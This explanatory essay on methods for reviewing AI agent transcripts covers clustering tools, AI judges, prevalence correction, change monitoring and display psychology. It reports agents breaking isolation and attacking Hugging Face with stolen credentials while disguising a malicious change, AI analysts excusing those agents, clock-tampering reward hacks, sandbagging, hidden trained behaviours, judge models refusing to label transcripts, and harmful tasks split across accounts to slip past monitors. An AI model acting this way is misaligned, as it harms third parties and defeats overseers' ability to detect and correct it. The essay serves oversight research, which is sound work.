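### Transcripts that are damning only together

Hodoscope compares many actions, but each action it highlights still has to look wrong to the person who reads it. No single step looks wrong in the earlier example, where three sessions together let a known fault reach users. Users can exploit the same weakness by dividing a harmful project among many accounts, because a monitor that scores one transcript at a time then receives only harmless fragments.

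Meerkat, a tool from April 2026, looks for sets of transcripts that are incriminating only in combination. Checking every combination is impractical, because 1,000 transcripts contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three. A practical tool has to group related transcripts first and then examine each group.

Which sessions count as related depends on the kind of harm. The three sessions in the example involve different actions, so a map of similar actions would place them far apart. They are related because they concern the same software, but Hodoscope's summaries omit such details by design. A tool for finding tasks split across sessions has to keep these details and group sessions by project, target or purpose.

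Weak evidence can add up quickly once related sessions are grouped. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI judge finds 5% of innocent sessions mildly suspicious, and 50% of sessions from a divided task. A single mild suspicion means little. But if the judge's errors are independent, a rule that flags any group of ten related sessions with at least five suspicious ones would catch 62% of the divided tasks and wrongly flag only about six innocent groups in 100,000.

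Such tools, including Meerkat, get worse as innocent transcripts are added, and the same example shows why. The rule would almost never raise a false alarm among 1,000 innocent groups, but it would raise about 64 among a million. Requiring six suspicious sessions instead of five would reduce the false alarms to about three, but also reduce the share of divided tasks caught from 62% to 38%. Real groupings also become less clean as the collection grows, because more innocent sessions resemble the guilty ones and end up in the same group. Results from a small test collection with a large share of bad transcripts are therefore likely to overstate how well such a tool would work on a company's full traffic.

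### Using the user's mood to choose what to read

A tool can also look within each transcript for a sign that something went wrong, instead of comparing transcripts with each other. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses the user's mood as such a sign. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and pick out those in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. They then consider whether the chatbot did anything to cause the change, and the system groups the results by theme.

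Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet program but gave an ambiguous instruction about what it should delete. The chatbot's program deleted entire rows, and the user reacted with surprise and annoyance at losing the data. The reply had looked reasonable until the user ran the program, so a judge would have struggled to fault it without seeing that reaction.

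Doubling the rate of violations roughly halves the number of conversations a reviewer must read to find one. Suppose 4% of conversations with worsening sentiment contain a violation, compared with 2% of the others (these rates are also invented). For a 95% chance of seeing a violation, a reviewer would need to read about 75 conversations with worsening sentiment, or about 150 of the others. But if sentiment worsens in a tenth of all conversations, that tenth would contain only 18% of the violations.

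The method is also weakest where users like what they get. Many people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o were pleased with it, so their sentiment would have given little warning. The same applies to users who are happy with a coding agent that oversells its work. Sentiment is another cue of modest validity, useful for selecting some of the transcripts to read but unsafe as the only way to select them.

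Sheahan also reports that the judges' grouped findings reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, without anyone telling the judges what to expect. This is encouraging, because people reading single conversations find diffuse patterns like a shift in tone hard to describe. The evidence would be stronger if the judges had found a difference that users and the company's own tests had missed. In a separate test, newer models were better judges than older ones, but that test contained a higher share of bad conversations than real traffic does, so it understates the problem of false alarms in practice.

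### When AI analysts take the agents' side

All these tools hand part of the reading to AI, and an investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how that can go wrong. In July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI invited three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

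METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as about 10,000 novels. A person reading one novel per working day would need 40 years to read that much. The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing.

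These AI analysts made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often did not emphasise the most important findings.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh because the agent had "approval from the board", which referred to the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

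An analyst that accepts agents' excuses will undercount misbehaviour by the agents that write the best excuses. Analysing more transcripts doesn't reduce this error, or others that differ between groups. METR also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it, though the investigators noticed no specific lie. GPT-5.6 Sol was the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents.

Hodoscope is partly protected, because a person makes the final judgement and can read the original action. But its summaries include a line on why the agent probably acted as it did. A summariser biased in the agent's favour could describe copying the answer as an attempt to understand the project's history, which would place it among innocent actions on the map. The reviewer would then have little reason to click on it. A second map, drawn from summaries that describe only what the agent did, would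 be a useful precaution.

METR considers that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available, although a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. The choice of transcripts also mattered. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any trace of the agents' main message board produced 1,196. The first selection therefore contained less than a quarter of what the investigators eventually reviewed, and any patterns in it were patterns among agents already under suspicion.

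One of their checks would work for any of the tools in this section. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to a transcript in their collection. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. People can check a sample this small, and because it is random, it does not depend on what an AI analyst rated as interesting.

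### Finding evidence and using it

Even accurate evidence may not lead an investigator to the right conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

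With ordinary questioning alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. In another condition it could also read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had selected as the most concerning or bizarre. Its success rate fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others:

| Hidden behaviour | Found by questioning alone | Found with Petri's summaries as well |
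|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. People could easily react the same way to a brightly coloured map. A reviewer busy explaining its red regions may never read the ordinary transcripts where they would have noticed something else.

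Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy and never identified the real pattern. OpenAI's testers similarly sensed that something was off with GPT-4o but didn't name the problem. A cluster of odd transcripts also gives a reviewer only partial help, because someone still has to work out what the transcripts have in common.

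Investigators also left good tools unused. One tool let them give a model the beginning of a text, outside the normal chat format, and see how it continued, but they never tried it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When a program generated many such openings and returned all the results, the success rate rose to 58%. A tool is therefore more likely to help if it automates the routine searching than if it depends on someone operating it well. Even so, on the models with the most resistant training, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 percentage points.

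Sheshadri and colleagues tested a fairly small AI model, so their figures don't apply to people. They cite little evidence on human investigators, and it is mixed. In one exercise, three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. In another, questioning the models was not enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

The proposed experiment with 400 transcripts could measure whether grouping tools help people. Another group of participants would get the same reading time, but with a map or a ranked list instead of the full collection. The experimenters would record whether the relevant transcripts appeared on the screen, whether the participant opened them, and whether they then described the link with deadlines. Hodoscope's ranks measure only how soon the relevant transcripts appear.

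## Counting misbehaviour and testing the counts

A map or a ranked list can suggest a pattern, but someone still has to find out whether it is real and how common it is. Usually, people or AI judges read transcripts one at a time and answer narrow questions about each, such as whether the agent skipped a check and whether the user mentioned a deadline. A program then counts the answers and compares groups of transcripts, so nobody has to keep hundreds of cases in mind. Dubois and colleagues describe this as turning transcripts into structured data that researchers can analyse with ordinary statistics.

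### Why arithmetic should do the combining

The case for this division of labour goes back to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as how well people would do in training. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled the research on human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of studies, and experts in 6–16%. The experts' level of experience made no difference to the result. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person, which suggests that vivid material can distract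 from more useful facts.

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that a formula does not need good weights. Experts are good at choosing what to look at and recording it, but much worse at combining it. In the lens-model example, the two cues have validities of 0.4 and 0.3, and their best weighted sum correlates 0.5 with the truth. Equal weights do almost as well, at (0.4 + 0.3)/√2, or 0.495, while the reviewer reached only 0.32.

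Meehl also described when an expert should overrule the formula. If a professor goes to the cinema almost every week, a formula will predict another visit, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will predict better. Similarly, an agent in a transcript may have skipped a check because it was broken, as the user had said earlier. A reader should take such facts into account when labelling the transcript, before any counting starts.

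The experts in these studies combined a handful of facts about one person, so the studies do not show how well anyone finds a pattern across many records. But their conclusion probably applies even more strongly to transcript review, since a reviewer has far more to combine. The formulas also used human judgements. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish the two methods by how they combine data, and the data can include an interviewer's ratings. A formula can therefore use human judgements of single cases, but its results depend on how good those judgements are.

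### How well AI judges label transcripts

METR built a dataset called MALT to test how well AI judges detect misbehaviour. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People read 2,690 of them and found that 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 contained behaviour that could distort a test of the agent's abilities. Only 103 of these were natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. METR found hardly any natural sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it told a model to underperform and had another model delete references to this instruction from the first model's written reasoning.

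The judges scored each transcript from 0 to 10. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless transcripts, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some of the missed cases were blatant. In one, an agent altered the clock so that its program appeared to run a thousand times faster, but the judge scored the transcript 0 and said the agent had not tampered with any timers.

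Hall and Thompson (*How reliably can AI audit AI?*, 2026) repeated the test in October with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging.

Sandbagging is harder to catch because it may leave no trace in what the agent does. METR's judges did noticeably worse on it when they could not see the agent's reasoning. METR also warns that its staged examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. In that case, the only sign might be a pattern across tasks, such as an agent failing easy problems in one subject while solving hard ones in others. A program that compares success rates might detect this pattern, which a judge reading single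 transcripts could not see.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are not yet suitable where someone must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The arithmetic largely supports this distinction, though estimating how common a rare behaviour is takes more care than they suggest.

### From flags to a rate

If 2% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, the earlier judge, which catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, flags 650. Only 160 of those, about a quarter, are bad, and the judge misses another 40 bad transcripts, so it is a poor way to find individual cases of misbehaviour.

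The count is still informative to anyone who knows the judge's error rates. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the true share of bad transcripts, the judge flags a share of H × p + F × (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

The corrected rate here is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

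The weak point is the false-alarm rate. With 650 flags out of 10,000, the estimate changes as follows:

| Assumed hit rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share of bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 6.5% | 0% |

An error of one point in the false-alarm rate can cut the estimated share of bad transcripts by two-thirds, while even a ten-point error in the hit rate hardly changes it. A one-point error in the false-alarm rate is hard to avoid. MALT has 1,014 human-checked harmless transcripts, and a false-alarm rate of 5% measured on that many has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. With that margin, the true share of bad transcripts could be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.7%.

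MALT also has 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes harmless but has not checked. Using them to measure the judge's false-alarm rate would overstate it, because METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. The judge would rightly flag most of the mislabelled transcripts, but those flags would count as false alarms. Its false-alarm rate would appear to be 0.06 × 0.80 + 0.94 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and the corrected share of bad transcripts would be negative. METR reports its judges' results only on the transcripts that people checked.

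The problem largely disappears when the behaviour is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a 2026 security study of add-on packages for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of the packages as vulnerable. Correcting for the classifier's hit rate of 82.5% and false-alarm rate of 5.8% gives 26.5%. If the false-alarm rate were one percentage point higher, the corrected figure would be 25.5%.

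At the other extreme, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe Pinterest's daily estimates of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If 0.1% of items are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of the flags wrong. They therefore write the judge's instructions to keep false alarms as low as possible while maintaining an acceptable hit rate.

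A judge that flags nothing is reassuring only if somebody has measured how much it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in conversations with a commercial AI agent. In one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing, and that result alone could not put an upper limit on the true rate of faults.

### What people should read

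Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Its standard error is approximately

√[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × F(1 − F)/m₀ + p² × H(1 − H)/m₁] / (H − F)

Here q is the share of transcripts the judge flagged, n is the number it labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of good and bad transcripts on which people measured its error rates. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 1,000 and m₁ = 100, the estimate is 2% with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Almost 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so running the judge on a million more transcripts would barely reduce the margin.

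The same amount of human reading can produce a much better estimate. Each row below assumes that people read 1,100 transcripts and label them correctly:

| What people read | Margin of error on a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 known good and 100 known bad transcripts, to measure the judge's errors | ±1.9 points |
| 1,100 transcripts drawn at random, with no judge | ±0.8 points |
| 350 flagged and 750 unflagged transcripts, drawn at random from each group | ±0.5 points |

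The last method works because the judge has already sorted the collection into flagged and unflagged transcripts. People find out what share of each group is really bad, then weight the two shares by group size (6.5% flagged and 93.5% unflagged). The margin of error is rough because the 750 unflagged transcripts would contain only about three bad ones, but the method needs no assumption about the judge's error rates.

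Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this kind of sampling to check AI judges that look for faults in tests of AI agents. They aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test, and weighted each transcript by the number it represented. The judges' hit rates ranged from 17% to 93%, depending on the model and the kind of fault. These rates may be too high, because the human reviewers could see the judges' answers, and knowing an AI's verdict can sway a reviewer.

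Reading 1,100 long transcripts takes one person more than four months. The first method is appealing because an organisation can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them on every later collection, but this is safe only if the error rates stay the same.

### Comparing groups

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters much less when comparing two groups. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 6.5% of one group and 5.75% of the other, when the true rates were 2% and 1%. If the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the false alarms and leaves the true gap multiplied by H − F. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows this for a similar problem in drug discovery. Here H − F is 0.75, so dividing the observed gap of 0.75 percentage points by it gives the true gap of one point. If the false-alarm rate were 6%, the estimate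 would still be 1.01 points.

But judges often make errors at different rates in the two groups. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's H − F was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's, so the judge could barely tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores using error rates measured on only one of them, the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In simulations, when the error rates differed enough, correcting the scores was worse than leaving them alone.

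Agents' habits can cause the same problem. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave models a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong number. Many models carried on with the right number without using the calculator again. A detector that looked for repeated calculations marked these cases as unverified, although the models had corrected the error. Such silent corrections made up 10% to 85% of the cases that could be decided, depending on the model. Ranking the models by this label would penalise those that correct errors silently. Human reviewers also agreed poorly with the verification labels, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

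A judge's errors also depend on the kind of work the agent is doing. Mohl and colleagues' judges flagged almost every transcript from a hacking test for improper access to answers, probably because hacking involves looking for information one isn't meant to have. An organisation that compares models or kinds of work should therefore have people read a sample from each group and measure the judge's errors separately for each.

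### Watching a rate over time

Oversight teams often want to know when an agent starts to behave worse. Running an ordinary test at the 5% level every week is a poor way to find out, because even if nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by adding up small pieces of evidence until they reach a threshold. With the judge from the earlier example, it works like this:

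1. Choose the normal share of flagged transcripts and a share that would be worrying. At a 2% rate of misbehaviour the judge flags 6.5%. If misbehaviour doubled to 4%, it would flag 8%.
2. Start with a score of zero. For each flagged transcript, add ln(0.08/0.065), or 0.208. For each unflagged one, add ln(0.92/0.935), which is −0.016.
3. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 4.6.

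Each step adds the logarithm of the ratio between the observation's probability at the worrying rate and its probability at the normal rate. While the agent behaves normally, the score drifts down by an average of 0.0016 per transcript and stays near zero. After misbehaviour doubles, the score drifts up by an average of 0.0017 per transcript. The chart would then raise an alarm after roughly 2,100 transcripts, and during normal behaviour it would raise a false alarm about once every 60,000 transcripts. A team with 1,000 sessions a day would notice the change in about two days and investigate a false alarm about every two months. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

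The share of transcripts flagged can rise because the agent behaves worse or because the judge flags more readily, and the chart doesn't show which. If a new version of the judge wrongly flagged 6.5% of good transcripts instead of 5%, the share flagged would rise to 8% with no change in the agent's behaviour. Pinterest treats sudden rises as suspect for this reason. When an alert goes off, the judge relabels the same items, and Dobi and colleagues send the ones that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting that anything has changed.

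### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients for more than twenty years. A public inquiry identified 215 victims, most of them elderly. Each death could pass as natural, so anyone who read one death certificate had little reason to doubt it. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice, noticed that too many of Shipman's patients were dying and told the coroner. The police found too little evidence to act, and Shipman killed again before his arrest that September.

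David Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked in 2003, in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, whether statistics could have raised the alarm sooner. Their test also adds up evidence, but never resets the score to zero. When the alternative is that the death rate has doubled, the score is

(observed deaths × ln 2) − expected deaths

The expected number of deaths accounts for factors such as the patients' ages. If a doctor with 20 expected deaths a year has 30, the score rises by 30 × 0.693 − 20, or about 0.8, every year and reaches 4.6 in the sixth. If the doctor has only the expected 20, it falls by about 6 a year. This is a drawback in long-term monitoring, because the score of a doctor who starts killing after ten good years must first climb back from far below zero. The cumulative-sum chart prevents this by resetting the score to zero whenever it would fall below.

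The test would have raised an alarm over Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data and on which patients' death rates he was compared with. He committed most of his murders between those dates, so the choice of expected death rate mattered a great deal. Choosing an expected rate of misbehaviour will matter for AI agents too, because a newly released model has no history and may do different work from the old one.

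This was also a test of one doctor already known to be guilty. Monitoring 10,000 doctors with a 1% chance of a false alarm for each would wrongly flag about 100 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter recounts in *The Art of Statistics* (2019) that a trial of such monitoring picked out a family doctor whose patients died at an even higher rate than Shipman's. The doctor worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes, and took care to help patients die at home instead of in hospital. An alarm is a reason to read the doctor's records, which are needed to explain the deaths.

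### When nobody knows how many sessions there were

Drug regulators face a version of the flagged-queue problem. They receive reports of suspected side effects but often do not know how many people took each drug, so they compare the mix of reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a certain side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs. A common rule of thumb is to look closer if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a standard test (chi-squared of 4 or more) suggests chance is an unlikely explanation.

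The same ratio works for a queue of flagged transcripts:

| | Flagged for skipping checks | Flagged for something else | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Older models | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

Skipped checks account for 15% of the new model's flags and 5% of the older models', a ratio of 3. But the ratio may be high only because the new model was flagged less often for other faults. If the new model ran 10,000 sessions and the older models ran 30,000, for example, both skipped checks in 0.3% of sessions. AI companies normally know how many sessions each model ran, so they should compare the rates per session and use the ratio only when that number is missing, as with complaints from users of open models.

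The ratio of observed to expected cases swings widely when counts are small. One case gives a ratio of 10 if chance predicts 0.1, and so do 100 cases if chance predicts 10. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyses side-effect reports for the World Health Organization, adds one half to both the observed and the expected number before dividing. This lowers the first ratio to 2.5 but the second only to 9.6.

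### Two hundred tests and ten false findings

Counting on this scale will produce false patterns. A team that checks ten kinds of misbehaviour against twenty circumstances runs 200 tests. If none of the links is real, about ten will still be statistically significant at the 5% level. AI tools make this worse because they can propose thousands of comparisons overnight and write a plausible explanation for each significant result.

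The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests and accepts only results with p-values below 0.00025. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also discards many real ones. The link between slow and skipped checks in the 1,000 invented sessions would fail this stricter test, even though it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a milder rule in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of accepted findings that are false. The team sorts the 200 p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank × 0.10/200, if it is willing to let 10% of its findings be false:

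| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 4 | 0.0019 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 |

The team finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts that result and every result above it in the list. If no later result qualifies, the team accepts four findings here, while the Bonferroni correction would accept one. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones. This rule suits a team choosing which leads to follow up, since it can tolerate one wasted investigation in ten.

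Both rules require the team to know how many comparisons it has made. Nobody knows that number after a reviewer has browsed a map freely or an AI tool has tried a great many groupings. Held-out confirmation solves this problem. The team sets aside some transcripts before anyone looks at them, searches the rest in any way it likes, writes down the exact patterns it expects and tests only those on the transcripts it set aside. If the search produces ten false patterns, an average of 0.25 will pass a two-sided 5% test in the predicted direction (10 × 0.025). Mohl and colleagues took a similar precaution when they stopped adjusting their judges before trying them on the test transcripts.

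Splitting existing data between exploration and testing can leave too few sessions to detect a real link reliably. If the team explored 500 of the 1,000 sessions and kept 500 for the test, the test would detect the real link between slow and skipped checks only a little more than half the time. It is usually better to explore all the sessions already collected and confirm the result on new ones. With 2,000 new sessions, the test would detect the link about 96% of the time.

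The new sessions should also come from different users or projects. If one developer's work appeared in both the search and the test, which could easily happen with the SWE-chat data, a quirk of one project could be mistaken for a general habit of the agent.

New data will not expose a bias in the judge, such as a tendency to flag any mention of deadlines, because the same judge labels both the old and new data. To rule this out, people have to read some of the transcripts, including unflagged ones, without knowing how the judge labelled them.

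## How the display changes what reviewers see

After a program has counted the cases, a person still has to decide whether the result shows a pattern worth acting on. How well they do this depends partly on whether they see transcripts, a table or a chart. Some displays make people more sensitive to real links. Others only shift people's criterion for reporting a link, so that they report more or fewer links whether or not the links are real. If reviewers report more patterns after a company changes its dashboard, the company can't tell whether their sensitivity has improved or only their criterion has shifted unless it also knows how often they report patterns that don't exist.

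### One case at a time, or all at once

William Ward and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic experiment in 1965, in *The Display of Information and the Judgment of Contingency*. People judged how much control cloud seeding had over rainfall, using records of whether there had been seeding and whether it had rained. One group saw the cases one at a time. Another saw only a table with the four totals, and a third saw the cases one at a time and then the table. Ward and Jenkins worked out which of several rules best matched each person's judgements. These are the figures that later writers usually quote:

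| What people saw | Share whose judgements best matched ΔP |
|---|---|
| Cases one at a time | 17% |
| Cases one at a time, then the table | 38% |
| The table only | 75% |

The percentages are less exact than they look. Shaklee and Tucker point out that Ward and Jenkins compared each person's judgements with seven rules and chose the rule with the highest correlation. The best rule correlated with people's judgements at 0.84 to 0.95 on average, but the rules' predictions often correlated above 0.5 with each other, and some as high as 0.8, so some people may have been assigned the wrong rule. But this problem affected all three groups, and it would be more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one as large as 17% against 75%.

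The middle row matters most for transcript review. These people watched the cases before seeing the totals, and only half as many of them followed ΔP as in the group that saw only the totals. They had probably formed an impression from the cases, which then influenced how they read the table. If so, a reviewer who reads transcripts for a month before opening a dashboard will get less from the dashboard than a colleague who has read none of them.

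People often get the idea for a comparison by reading transcripts, so some reviewers could still read them first and propose links. Someone who had not read them could then judge the totals. This advice rests mainly on one old experiment about rain, but following it takes almost no effort.

### Training, sorting and the wording of the question

Shaklee and Tucker tested three easier ways to improve people's judgements. In their first experiment, 80 school students looked through small decks of cards. Each card showed two things, such as whether a plant had received a lot of water or a little, and whether it was healthy or sick. The students then said which way the two things were related, if at all. A five-minute talk beforehand about strong, weak and absent relationships raised the average score from 1.6 to 1.9 out of 3.

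Telling students to sort the cards into a two-by-two grid made no difference (1.76 against 1.75), but this was a weak test of whether sorting helps, because half of the students who weren't told to sort the cards did so anyway. In the more informative second experiment, 184 college students saw the cases already arranged in a grid, but only 33% of them answered as if they were comparing the two rates. Another 35% compared confirming cases with disconfirming ones, the strategy that fails badly in the deadline example. A display should therefore print the rates as well as the grid.

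The wording of the question mattered too. Students who were asked which way two things were related scored 2.05 out of 3 on average. Those who were asked whether an outcome was more, less or equally likely under one condition compared with the other scored 2.29. Two-thirds of the problems contained a real relationship, so part of this gain could come from a greater readiness to report one. But the second wording also makes clear which two rates to compare, and a review form can easily use it.

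Practice with the right answers seems to help less. In *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965), people judged how much a choice between two responses affected an outcome over 60 trials. According to Shaklee and Tucker, two practice problems with feedback made people less likely to rely on the overall rate of success, but no more likely to use a correct rule.

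### Six in a hundred

The display can show rates as percentages or as counts of cases. Psychologists call counts "natural frequencies" when they come straight from sorting a group of cases, without rescaling. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that such counts help people work out what a positive test result means.

Reviewers face the same problem with every flag. Take the earlier AI judge, with its 80% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, and a base rate of 2%. To find the chance that a flagged transcript is bad from these percentages, a reviewer has to calculate

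(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05)

When the display uses natural frequencies, the reviewer reads that 20 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and that the judge flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 good ones. So 16 of the 65 flagged transcripts are bad, or about 25%. The counts are easier to use because they already include the base rate, so the reviewer doesn't have to account for it separately.

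The improvement is large, but most people still get the answer wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss examined the remaining failures in a paper in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019) and found that many participants had turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck. It is safer for the display to do the last step as well and show that about 16 of every 65 flags are correct.

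Rates for two conditions are easier to compare when they share a denominator. In the deadline example, the natural frequencies are 6 of 100 sessions with a deadline and 6 of 300 without, and a hurried reader may notice only that both counts are 6. Writing them as "6 in 100" and "2 in 100" makes the difference plain, although the second figure is no longer a natural frequency. The display should still include the original counts, because "6 in 100" could also describe 600 cases among 10,000 sessions, which would be far stronger evidence.

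### How weak a correlation the eye can detect

Charts might seem better suited than numbers to revealing faint patterns. For correlations, psychologists have measured how faint. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, showed 20 people pairs of scatterplots with 100 points each and asked which plot was more strongly correlated. They adjusted the difference until people were right 75% of the time. This is the just noticeable difference, and it followed a simple law:

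jnd = k × (1/b − r)

Here r is the midpoint between the two correlations, and the best-fitting values were k = 0.24 and b = 0.907. The smallest difference people can detect shrinks steadily as the correlation rises, from about 0.24 when starting at zero to about 0.06 when starting at 0.8. People are therefore worst at telling correlations apart near zero, where weak signals lie. Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, later found the same straight-line law for plots of this kind.

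With 100 points on a scatterplot, people are not much worse at detecting a correlation than a statistical test, which needs a correlation of about 0.2 for significance at the 5% level. With 1,000 points, a test needs only about 0.06. Rensink and Baldridge always used 100 points, so their law doesn't show whether people could also detect weaker correlations in a denser plot.

They also measured how strong a correlation looks by asking people to adjust one plot until it seemed halfway between two others. A correlation of about 0.74 looked halfway between no correlation and a perfect one. By their formula, a correlation of 0.1 looks only 4% of the way from none to perfect. In the experiment by Jennings, Amabile and Ross, people who judged lists of number pairs reached the middle of the scale only at about 0.85. The two methods differ, but a scatterplot probably does make correlations easier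 to see, though not enough for people to notice the weakest ones.

Other charts are mostly worse. Harrison, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber’s Law*, repeated the test online with 1,687 people and nine kinds of chart. Their fitted lines imply the following thresholds for telling a correlation from zero:

| Chart | Positive correlation | Negative correlation |
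|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Parallel coordinates (a line joins each pair of values) | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Line chart, sorted by one variable | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Line chart, unsorted | 0.40 | too close to guessing |
| Stacked bars | too close to guessing | 0.20 |

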